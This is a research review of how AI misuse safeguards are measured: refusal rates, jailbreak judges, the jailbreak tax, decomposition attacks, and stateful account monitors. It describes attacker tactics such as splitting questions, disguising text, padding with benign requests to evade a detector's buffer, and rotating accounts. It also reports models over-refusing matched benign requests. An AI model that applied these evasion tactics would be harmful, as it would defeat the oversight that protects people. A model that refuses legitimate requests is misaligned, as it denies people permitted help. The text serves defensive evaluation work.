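Evaluators routinely judge safeguards by the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, or by the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have obtained harmful output. Both are much easier to measure than uplift. But neither accounts for what the attacker could do without the guarded model, and both can misrepresent even how much harmful output that model provided.

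GPT-5 refused almost every BSD question when asked directly, yet still gave an attacker who split up the questions an uplift of about 26 points. A high attack success rate can also mislead. Weak models can already do most of HarmBench's tasks, so an attack that gets a leading model to do 80% of them may give the attacker nothing new.

A model that refuses often is not necessarily careful. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible. On one benchmark, though, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused less than 1% of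 the harmless requests and complied with less than 1% of the harmful ones.

### Answers that do not help

Early jailbreak studies often counted a response as a success if it didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. GPT-4 responded, but mostly with text too vague or incoherent to help anyone.

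They built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with an automated judge that scores each response from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. The judge rates the response from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. An empty answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

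Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank the 17 jailbreaks in the wrong order (its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). The attacks that avoided the most refusals often produced the lowest-quality answers.

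StrongREJECT was a big improvement, but it can't measure uplift. Its judge rates whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is correct. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the responses easy to grade and safe to publish, but an attack could get a perfect score while giving the attacker only what a web search would.

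Phrase matching still produces very different results from stricter judges. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. For one family of attacks, phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%. That family ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third.

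The disagreement alone doesn't prove which judge is right, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels. But they read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request. On another attack, the classifier was the stricter judge, giving a success rate of zero, while the judge following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 37.3%.

### How often judges are wrong

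*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of the two test sets has 330 responses, none of them refusals. People had labelled only 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks, but counting every non-refusal as a success would have given an attack success rate of 100%.

One judge, from the JailbreakBench benchmark, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of these responses. Its published scores imply that it counted about 85 successes, of which about 30 were wrong, and missed about 18 real ones. The two kinds of error mostly cancel, so its overall success rate of 26% looks close to the true 22%. But more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures, which would matter a lot to an evaluator trying to identify which requests got through.

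False positives matter most when a safeguard works well. The best judge in Mu's comparison, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed responses as successes on the other test set. Suppose a safeguard lets through one useful answer in every 100 responses. With that error rate, the measured attack success rate would be nearly 7%, and about six in seven of the counted successes would be false. A safeguard that let through one useful answer in every 1,000 responses would score about 6%, nearly the same as the first, which lets through ten times as many.

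JADES was the most accurate judge on both test sets, though its developers had created one of them. Even human labels are imperfect, because people sometimes disagree about whether a response is useful. Automated judges can disagree much more. The three in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) had a Fleiss κ of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### One attempt or a hundred

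An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks. In their original setup, one attack led the other by 32 percentage points. When they limited both to five responses per request, which also meant changing how the leading attack searched for a working prompt, the leading attack fell 50 points behind. In another experiment, they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. Phrase matching counted at least one success for every request, and the judge using StrongREJECT's instructions counted at least one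 for half of them, so a model that refuses once may still answer if someone keeps asking.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same thing and each measures it accurately. They liken a common mistake to comparing one medical treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair. Comparing the best of 25 attempts with a single attempt has the same problem.

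### The jailbreak tax

Some jailbreaks get the model to answer, but less well than it normally would. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They needed questions with known answers and a version of the model that would answer them freely, which is hard to arrange for hazardous subjects. So they used questions that models normally answer and made the models refuse them.

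The researchers told some Llama models not to answer questions about biology or mathematics, and trained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs, and the model then refused most of them. Because the new wording might also have made the problems harder, they wrote another version about harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

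They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's accuracy that is lost:

tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards.

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so the tax does not include refusals. Some of the eight jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy in mathematics. The tax had no clear relationship with the success rate. Two attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but attacks on that model removed up to 26% of its accuracy.

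Let s be the share of questions on which a jailbreak gets an answer, and t the tax. If the attacker gives up after a refusal, the misuse rate is

r_attack = s × (1 − t) × r_unguarded.

Suppose an unguarded model answers 90% of questions correctly. A jailbreak gets an answer 99% of the time but has a jailbreak tax of 80%, meaning its answers are correct only a fifth as often as the unguarded model's. The attacker then gets correct answers to about 18% of questions (0.99 × 0.2 × 90%). If the questions have four options, random guessing would get about 25% right.

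Guessing also limits how large the tax can be. Without safeguards, Llama 3.1 70B answered 79.2% of the four-option biology questions correctly. If a jailbreak wiped out all its knowledge, the model would still get about 25% right by guessing, so the tax would be only 68%. Mathematics problems without answer options don't have this limit, so the taxes in the two subjects are not directly comparable.

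Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models generally lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that among newer models, the more capable ones lost less. They tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Under the strongest attack, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy.

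The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text, and the weaker Claude models often could not decipher it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The tax was larger on questions that need more reasoning, at 21.8% on GPQA Diamond compared with 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore still make models much worse at long tasks, though the evidence is limited. For short questions, the evidence supports Zhu and colleagues' recommendation that developers not count on jailbreaks making a leading model much less capable.

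### Models that refuse everything

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. It would also provide no uplift, so measuring uplift would not show that the model refuses legitimate requests too. Evaluators need to include matched benign requests, which are about the same subjects as the harmful ones but have legitimate purposes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 matched benign ones. They sent each request once in plain text and once in a disguised format of the kind some attacks use. The table gives the refusal rates.

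| Model | Harmful, plain | Benign, plain | Harmful, disguised | Benign, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama stopped distinguishing between harmful and benign requests when they were disguised. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on benign ones. Llama's gap fell from 82 points in plain text to zero in the disguised format, while Qwen's fell from 81 to 61. An evaluator who looked only at disguised harmful requests would miss this difference and conclude that all four models were about equally safe, with Llama slightly ahead.

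The disguised requests came with a sentence announcing that the text was encoded, and that sentence alone could trigger refusals. When the researchers put it in front of unencoded requests, Llama's refusal rate on the benign ones rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's rate hardly changed, so its smaller loss came from the disguise itself.

Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Tülu 3's developers released copies of the model from several stages of its training. Between the first and last copies, the refusal rate on disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, while the harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points. The model had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a test with only harmful requests would have made it look slightly less safe.

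The benign requests also showed that the binary jailbreak judge Zhang and colleagues used was faulty. It flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to these requests as successful attacks, and all of those flags were mistakes because a plain, harmless request can't jailbreak a model. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it produced was within about one percentage point of the share of responses that weren't refusals. The judge was in effect detecting non-refusal, so they decided not to report attack success rates.

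The study used a separate judge to identify refusals, and told it to count responses that were irrelevant or only repeated the request. Of the refusals the judge found, one annotator classified 63% as repetition or irrelevance, and another classified 49% that way. Much of the apparent caution may therefore have been confusion. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that a more capable model could understand the disguised text and answer it.

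The main comparison covers only small models and one kind of disguise. With another disguise, Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero, so the drop to zero was specific to that model and the first disguise. But whatever the exact numbers, a test with only harmful requests can't detect refusals of legitimate ones in any format.

### Crediting the right safeguard

Many services apply several safeguards in sequence, and it isn't always clear which one stopped a request. Mahato (*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, 2026) studied biology assistants with two layers. The provider's model can refuse a request. If it answers, an added controller can allow the answer, attach a warning, remove part of it or refuse to deliver it.

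Let P be 1 if the provider refuses and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the controller intervenes on an answer that reaches it. The user meets an intervention of some kind when

I = P + (1 − P) × D

equals 1. Mahato defines selectivity, S, as the intervention rate on dual-use requests, which could serve harmful ends, minus the rate on matched benign requests. Averaging the formula over each group and subtracting one average from the other gives

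S = S_P + ΔS_D,

where S_P is the selectivity of the provider's refusals alone, and ΔS_D is the change that the controller makes.

The main experiment combined two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three controllers. To pass, a combination had to show positive selectivity and intervene on no more than 20% of ordinary biology questions, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Two of the six combinations passed, both with Opus.

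All of the selectivity came from Opus's own refusals. Opus refused all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 matched benign ones, so its selectivity was 100% − 44.7%, or 55.3 points. A controller that looked for features of the text such as numbered steps added 0.0 points. The other controller, which used a Gemini model as a moderator, lowered selectivity by 4.3 points because it intervened on two more benign requests. All of the moderator's valid verdicts allowed the answer, so the two extra ones apparently came from malformed outputs, which Mahato counted as interventions.

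Opus had already refused every dual-use request, so the controllers had no chance to catch one, and this result doesn't show that they were useless. Testing them properly would require harmful requests that the provider's model answers.

The formula also credits the provider first because its model acts first. If both safeguards would catch the same requests, the second gets no credit, even though it would still protect users if the first failed. An evaluator can see this overlap by testing each safeguard alone and both together.

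Whether a combination met the 20% limit depended heavily on which legitimate requests were used. In the final test, the two successful combinations intervened on less than 4% of ordinary biology questions, but on 45% and 49% of the benign requests that closely matched the dual-use ones. Mahato then tested both on 104 new pairs of requests and applied the limit to the benign half. Both exceeded it. The combination with the Gemini moderator intervened on 42 of the 104 benign requests (40%), and the other on 31 (30%).

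Opus accounted for 31 of those interventions, about 30% of the benign requests. Since a controller can only add interventions, no controller could have brought the rate below 20%. The text-based controller caught 3 of the 12 harmful requests that Opus had let through, without stopping any more benign ones. This is promising, but 12 requests are too few to show that the controller would work reliably.

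Mahato also wanted to know whether the delivered answers still contained dangerous information, since an answer can carry a warning and still be harmful. This required an automated judge that could tell when someone had added or removed relevant content. Mahato collected 7,200 judgments from three families of judge models that each scored several criteria at once. The judges correctly identified the direction of the change between 36.1% and 59.4% of the time. None reached the required 90%, so Mahato made no claim about how much dangerous content the safeguards removed.

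A follow-up study tested ways to improve the judges. Scoring one criterion at a time raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and using ordered categories instead of continuous scores raised it by 10.8. The study tested the judges on artificial edits, so they could still miss a subtle but dangerous detail in a real answer.

Mahato's "uplift" is the change from a chosen reference condition in four separate benchmark measures: accuracy on ordinary biology questions, intervention on legitimate tasks, selectivity, and correct answers to WMDP questions. This is quite different from BSD's uplift, and Mahato's study has no attacker with a weak model. The study's 55.3 points of selectivity are therefore not comparable with BSD's 26 points of uplift.

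Evaluators could still use the same calculation for misuse uplift. Suppose an attacker gets 30 points of uplift when a company relies on its model's refusals, and 28 when the company adds a monitor. The monitor reduced uplift by 2 points, regardless of how many requests it flagged.

### What refusal rates are good for

Refusal rates are quick and cheap to measure. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on their 313 requests and score the responses in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. Phrase matching costs even less and, as Mu points out, is fully reproducible. Measuring uplift requires difficult questions, reliable answer keys, a well-developed attack and an up-to-date baseline. Few teams could produce all of these for every new version of a model.

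Refusal rates are also fairly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues reran the same tests, between 42% and 88% of the responses changed, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts did. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges from different model families gave similar rates for refusals of harmless requests but quite different rates for harmful compliance.

This makes refusal rates useful for regression tests, in which a company sends the same requests before and after an update to check that nothing has broken. A sudden change, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28-point rise on BioTIER, is a good reason to investigate. Distinguishing a small change from chance requires a larger test. Tülu 3's 5-point decline came from five of 100 verdicts, which all changed in the same direction, and chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time.

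Refusal rates can also measure policy compliance directly. If a company promises that its model will decline certain requests, the refusal rate on those requests shows how often the model does so, whether or not another model would answer. The attacker's alternatives also matter less when the output itself is the harm, as with a threatening message to a real person. For technical help, an evaluator could use refusal rates on harmful and matched benign requests as a routine check, and measure uplift before major releases.

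### From published results to remaining uplift

Developers and government institutes sometimes publish part of what a reader would need to calculate the remaining uplift. For example, a developer study by Zhu and colleagues reports how often attacks got past Anthropic's classifiers and how much accuracy the jailbroken models kept. But the classifier test used 25 harmful biology prompts, and the accuracy figures come from other questions. The study also compares each jailbroken model with its own normal performance, not with an open-weight model that an attacker could download. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 can't supply that baseline, because it didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

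To calculate the remaining uplift from a jailbreak, a reader would need four figures for the same tasks: the share of tasks on which the attack gets an answer, the jailbreak tax, the unguarded model's score and the weak model's score. If the attacker uses the weak model after a refusal, and it does equally well on those tasks, then

uplift = s × (1 − t) × r_unguarded + (1 − s) × r_weak − r_weak.

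Suppose a developer reports that an attack gets answers on 95% of tasks with a tax of 8%, and that the unguarded model scores 85%. An attacker who already has a weak model that scores 25% gains about 51 points. If the weak model scores 68%, as Qwen2.5-72B did on BSD, the gain is about 10 points. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, could include the answer rate, the tax and both models' scores without revealing any test questions.

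## Measuring safeguards that track a user's requests over time

The uplift calculations so far apply to an attacker who can keep sending requests until the test ends. A stateful defence can find a pattern across a user's requests, which lets the company close the account before the attack is complete. How much this reduces uplift depends on how many attackers the defence catches and how soon. If it also flags too many ordinary customers by mistake, the company may not be able to use it.

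### Detection measures and the base rate

A detector gives each account a score, and the company flags the accounts that score above some threshold. Recall is the share of malicious accounts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also the false-positive rate.

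AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Precision also depends on how common malicious accounts are. Suppose 100 of a company's million accounts are malicious. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of them, along with 9,999 ordinary accounts, so its precision is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and ordinary accounts, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%.

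For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one ordinary account in 11,000. An evaluator would need to test about 33,000 ordinary accounts and see no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But most of the area under the curve comes from false-positive rates that no company could accept, so a detector with a high AUC may still be useless in practice.

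Low precision matters less if a flag leads to further review instead of a ban. Suppose a second check catches 95% of the malicious accounts that reach it and wrongly confirms 1% of the ordinary ones. About 86 malicious and 100 ordinary accounts would remain flagged, a precision of 46%. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is optimistic if both checks are based on the same requests.

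### BSD's detectors

Brown and colleagues first tested detectors on single requests. They took the harmful requests from attacks on BSD questions and the harmless ones from the same attacks on WMDP questions, since guarded models answer WMDP questions anyway. Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of divided questions, not much better than chance.

The researchers then trained Llama Guard on 20% of the harmful and harmless requests, which raised its AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for decomposition. These conditions favour the defender, because the training requests came from the same attacks as the test requests. A company would usually have to detect attacks it hadn't trained on.

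A detector could judge users instead of single requests by reading each user's most recent requests. But it can read only so many at once, and the researchers assumed a limit of about 30. An attacker who also sends many harmless requests can push the harmful ones out of this window.

BSD's stateful defence therefore keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones. The trained Llama Guard scores every request, and a buffer holds the user's 30 highest-scoring ones. When a new request arrives, a classifier reads the buffer in order of suspicion and labels the user harmful or benign. The company refuses all further requests from a user labelled harmful.

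The buffer raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the classifier, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, a much smaller model. Finding a pattern across requests apparently takes a more capable model than scoring them one at a time.

The precision figures are harder to interpret. The table gives precision at 90% recall for decomposition attacks as harmful requests become rarer.

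| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The paper's "FPR" column contains false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong. Each value equals one minus the precision beside it, and the values for the buffer range from 81% to 87%. "FPR" usually means false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary users who get flagged and can be far lower or higher.

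Brown and colleagues don't state what share of the tested users were malicious, which is needed to calculate the false-positive rate. With a precision of 17.4% at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would be about 9% if 2% of the users were malicious, 22% if 5% were, and 88% if 17% were. Even at a 9% false-positive rate, if one in 10,000 of a company's accounts were malicious, only about one in 970 flags would be correct.

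The bottom row suggests that the true rate may be high. The researchers describe user histories of 10 to 400 requests. If one request in 4,000 is harmful, a malicious user with 400 requests has only about a 10% chance of having sent a harmful one. A detector could then reach 90% recall only by flagging nearly everyone, and its precision would roughly equal the share of malicious users in the sample. Longer histories in that row, or a guarantee of at least one harmful request per malicious user, would remove this problem. But precision is about the same in the top row, where detection should be much easier.

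The table probably also exaggerates the buffer's advantage. Precision in the single-request column appears to be calculated over requests, so it falls automatically as harmful requests become rarer. If so, the first three rows imply a false-positive rate that stays between about 54% and 60%. Precision in the buffer column is calculated over users, and the share of malicious users presumably didn't change much. The rise in AUC is better evidence that the buffer helps.

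The same model produced both the harmless and the harmful requests in BSD, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising which model wrote the text. However, any alarming wording that GPT-4.1 added to the BSD questions may survive in the pieces. The harmless users also ask only about subjects close to hazardous ones. Most real customers would be easier to clear, but the dataset lacks a company's hardest cases, such as a working virologist with years of legitimate questions.

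### Two benchmarks for attacks across sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, a set of 54 scenarios in which an AI agent has a job such as customer support or code review. A written policy for each job defines what counts as a violation. In 26 scenarios, someone spreads an attack over several sessions. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the last 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

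Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One reads each session separately, one reads the full log, and one reads a buffer of up to 50 high-ranking fragments. In a harder version of the attacks, a language model reworded sessions that the session-by-session detector had caught.

| What the detector reads | Attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
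|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The session-by-session detector was bound to do worse on the reworded attacks, because they were designed to get past it. The full-log detector's drop from 23 to 13 is more informative. It was given every message, and even the longest log filled less than a seventh of the model's context window, yet it caught fewer attacks than the detector that read only the buffer. This supports the idea behind BSD's buffer, that choosing what a detector reads can work better than giving it everything.

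The sample is small, though. The buffer outperformed the full log by only two scenarios on the original attacks, and zero false alarms in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 20%.

CSTM-Bench also uses "precision" to mean one minus the false-positive rate. The buffer detector had 3 false alarms in 28 harmless scenarios, so its "precision" is 89%. If one account in 10,000 were malicious, its precision in the usual sense, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, would be about 0.09%. The benchmark's overall score favors the full-log detector because it includes a measure of running cost on which that detector automatically gets full marks. As a result, the full-log detector scores 0.87 on the original attacks and the buffer detector only 0.78.

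Azarafrooz took some care to prevent accidental differences from revealing which sessions were harmful. The same process generates harmful and harmless sessions, and both contain padding that suits the agent's job. But Azarafrooz built the attack-like work from prepared templates, and it follows only two patterns. Azarafrooz says the scores do not support claims about detection rates on real traffic.

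In FragBench, Mehta and colleagues used detectors that analyse what an agent does with its tools instead of what the user writes. Each event, meaning a tool call or result, becomes a point in a graph, and links connect events that share a session, follow one another or mention the same file or web address. The researchers trained four neural networks designed for graphs and three simpler classifiers to label each event as malicious or benign.

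The results are given as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Overall F1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, and all four graph networks scored higher than the simpler classifiers. But for individual campaigns, the best network's F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, while its accuracy stayed at about 95%.

The base rate of malicious events explains most of this variation. For each campaign, the researchers combined its malicious events with all the benign events in the test set. The reported scores imply that the network wrongly flagged about 5% of benign events in each campaign. In the campaign with an F1 of 0.81, malicious events made up about 12% of the total, and precision was around 70%. In the campaign with an F1 of 0.06, they made up about 0.2%, and precision was around 3%. The share of malicious events in a real company's traffic would be much closer to that of the second campaign.

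Scoring whole chains of activity instead of single events could make false alarms more common. FragBench gives each chain the score of its most suspicious event. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of events independently, 64% of harmless chains with 20 events would have at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster in certain chains, which would lower this figure, but evaluators should still measure false alarms per account as well as per event.

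A more basic doubt about FragBench's results is that a detector could score well by telling real logs from invented ones. The malicious records come from agents that ran tools in a sandbox, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the benign logs in full, including the tools' output. A detector could pick up this difference because its inputs include the size of each request and response, which tools the agent used, and how often they failed.

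Mehta and colleagues knew about this risk. Their first benign records were almost trivial to separate from the attacks, so they matched the lengths of the activity chains, adjusted the size of the outputs and added errors to about 30% of the pieces. They acknowledge that other differences may remain. A simple check would be to run some benign tasks in the same sandbox and give the records to the trained detectors. If the detectors flagged most of these records, the detectors had learned to recognise real logs instead of attacks.

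The researchers split the data by sample rather than by campaign, so the test also seems to include other variations of campaigns that the detectors had trained on. Testing the detectors on whole campaigns left out of the training data would show whether they can recognise a new attack.

### When the monitor raises the alarm

A detector that identifies an attacker only after the attack has limited value. CSTM-Bench measures the share of attacks that a detector catches before the final harmful action, but in every row of the results, this equals the share it catches at any point. The test gives one verdict per scenario and, if the verdict is positive, counts every part of the attack as detected. The full-log detector can therefore get credit for warning of an action before it happened, even though the action was already in the log it read.

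*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) measures timing better by defining a harm window for each record of an agent at work. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes with the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

In one record of 72 messages, the agent commits to its first harmful action at message 25 and carries out the goal at message 68. An alarm at message 14 would be too early, because by then the agent has only prepared material it might never use, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late.

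The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag at most 10% of benign records. The table gives decomposition results for four of them, all using Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The user's intent, from the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
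| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that a model extracts first | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers inspected, one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

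A company may want a stateful defence to raise the alarm early, since this stops the attacker sooner. The limit on false positives gives some protection to ordinary users who take similar preparatory steps, but that protection depends on the benign records, which don't include the same preparation followed by a harmless ending. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether a defence that raises early alarms is predicting attacks accurately or raising the alarm too readily.

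The start of the window is also uncertain. A language model decided where each window opened, and when a model from another company relabelled 40 records, the two chose the same message in only 27. Allowing alarms up to four messages early raised the monitors' scores by 14 to 27 points. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same records they used for the results, and setting them on separate records lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 points on average.

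The researchers also made copies of the harmful records in which the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful action, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these records with most of the models tested. A monitor that judges the user's intent often gave the refusal itself a suspicion score above 8 out of 10.

The benchmark treats these alarms as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor that interrupts an agent, since the refusal has already prevented the harm. But for account monitoring, a refused request can be useful evidence about the user. GPT-5 declined about half of the pieces in BSD's decomposition attacks, and a defence that ignored those refusals would lose some of its clearest signals. Evaluators should decide how to count refusals based on what the company does after an alarm.

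This benchmark is also easier than BSD in that each record contains the whole attack in a single conversation, so the monitor does not have to connect separate sessions. Poor timing here suggests that timing would be at least as difficult across sessions.

### Counting uplift only until the account is stopped

Detection results and uplift scores usually appear separately, but an evaluator can combine them. The attacker gets credit for tasks completed with the guarded model before the company stops the account, and has only the weak model for the rest:

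uplift before detection = (tasks completed before the stop + tasks the weak model completes afterwards) / all tasks − r_weak.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker has 20 tasks and sends the guarded model six requests for each. The weak model alone completes 5 tasks, or 25%.

| Account stopped after | Completed before the stop | Completed afterwards | Misuse rate | Uplift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
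| Never | 12 of 20 | None left | 60% | 35 |
| 114 requests | 11 of 19 | 0 of 1 | 55% | 30 |
| 48 requests | 5 of 8 | 3 of 12 | 40% | 15 |
| 5 requests | None finished | 5 of 20 | 25% | 0 |

The defence catches the attacker in the last three rows, so recall is the same in each. The uplift ranges from 0 to 30 points.

The uplift depends on when the account stops working, which may be well after the detector flags it. If the detector flags the account at request 48 but a reviewer doesn't close it until two days later, the attacker may have finished all 20 tasks by then. In that case, the uplift would be 35 points, the same as with no detector.

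Some attackers will escape detection altogether. If the defence catches a share R of attackers after they have done a share f of their tasks, and the tasks are similar, the average uplift is

Δ × (1 − R + R × f),

where Δ is the uplift without detection. With Δ at 35 points, R at 90% and f at 40%, the average is about 16 points. Catching every attacker at the same stage would lower it to 14. Catching 90% of them twice as early would lower it to about 10, so in this example speed matters more than the last few points of recall.

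An average can be the wrong measure when a single completed task would do great harm. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of completing each task and the company stops them after eight attempts, they have almost certainly completed at least one. For this reason, Brown and colleagues state a stricter aim for BSD, under which the defender succeeds only if it flags the attacker before they can complete a harmful task.

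Their published results don't show how often this happens, because they measure how well the buffer classifies sampled histories, not the request at which each attacker would lose access. The buffer's size suggests that it would detect some attackers late. If an attacker splits every question into 12 parts, 30 harmful requests are enough for two whole questions and half of a third. An evaluator with access to BSD could run the attack and the defence together, one request at a time, and record how many questions the attacker answers before losing access.

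Testing harmful and harmless requests together would also show how many extra requests an attacker has to send to hide the harmful ones. An attacker who splits a question into six parts has to send 600 requests if only one in 100 is to be harmful, and 6,000 if only one in 1,000 is. With limited time or money, they would complete fewer tasks even if the detector never caught them. The budget for the test should therefore include the harmless requests.

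### One attacker, several accounts

These calculations assume that the company can tell which requests come from the same person. In the invented example, stopping the account after 48 requests limits the uplift to 15 points. An attacker with three accounts could finish all 20 tasks before losing the third, which would bring the uplift back to 35 points. If they also divided each task among the accounts, each account's history would contain less evidence, and detection might take longer.

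Besides the cost of creating new accounts, Brown and colleagues point to the identity checks that banks must do by law. AI companies could use similar checks or stricter payment verification to make disposable accounts harder to obtain. They also cite Anthropic's bans in the GTG-1002 case as evidence that companies can act against accounts in practice. But they acknowledge that Anthropic did not specify how the group had spread its activity across identities, so the case doesn't show that a detector alone could have linked the accounts.

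Identity checks would do little against stolen credentials. An activist in Anthropic's 2026 report used other customers' API keys, and so would have benefited from any check those customers had already passed. Anthropic would also be slower to block such an account, since that would cut off a legitimate customer.

Another response is to link requests by their content. In FragBench, Mehta and colleagues link tool calls that have nearly identical instructions, even if they share no session or file. This could work well when an attacker reuses commands against several targets, but would probably work less well for biology questions, where the pieces of a task may have few words in common. It could also link strangers who copied from the same tutorial. FragBench's overall scores do not show how much these links help against someone who changes accounts.

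Evaluators can include account rotation in the test rather than assume that each attacker uses one account. They could report the uplift an attacker gets before detection with one, five and twenty accounts, and what the accounts cost. If uplift rises sharply with more accounts, better ways of linking accounts will help more than a better detector.

### The privacy cost of keeping histories

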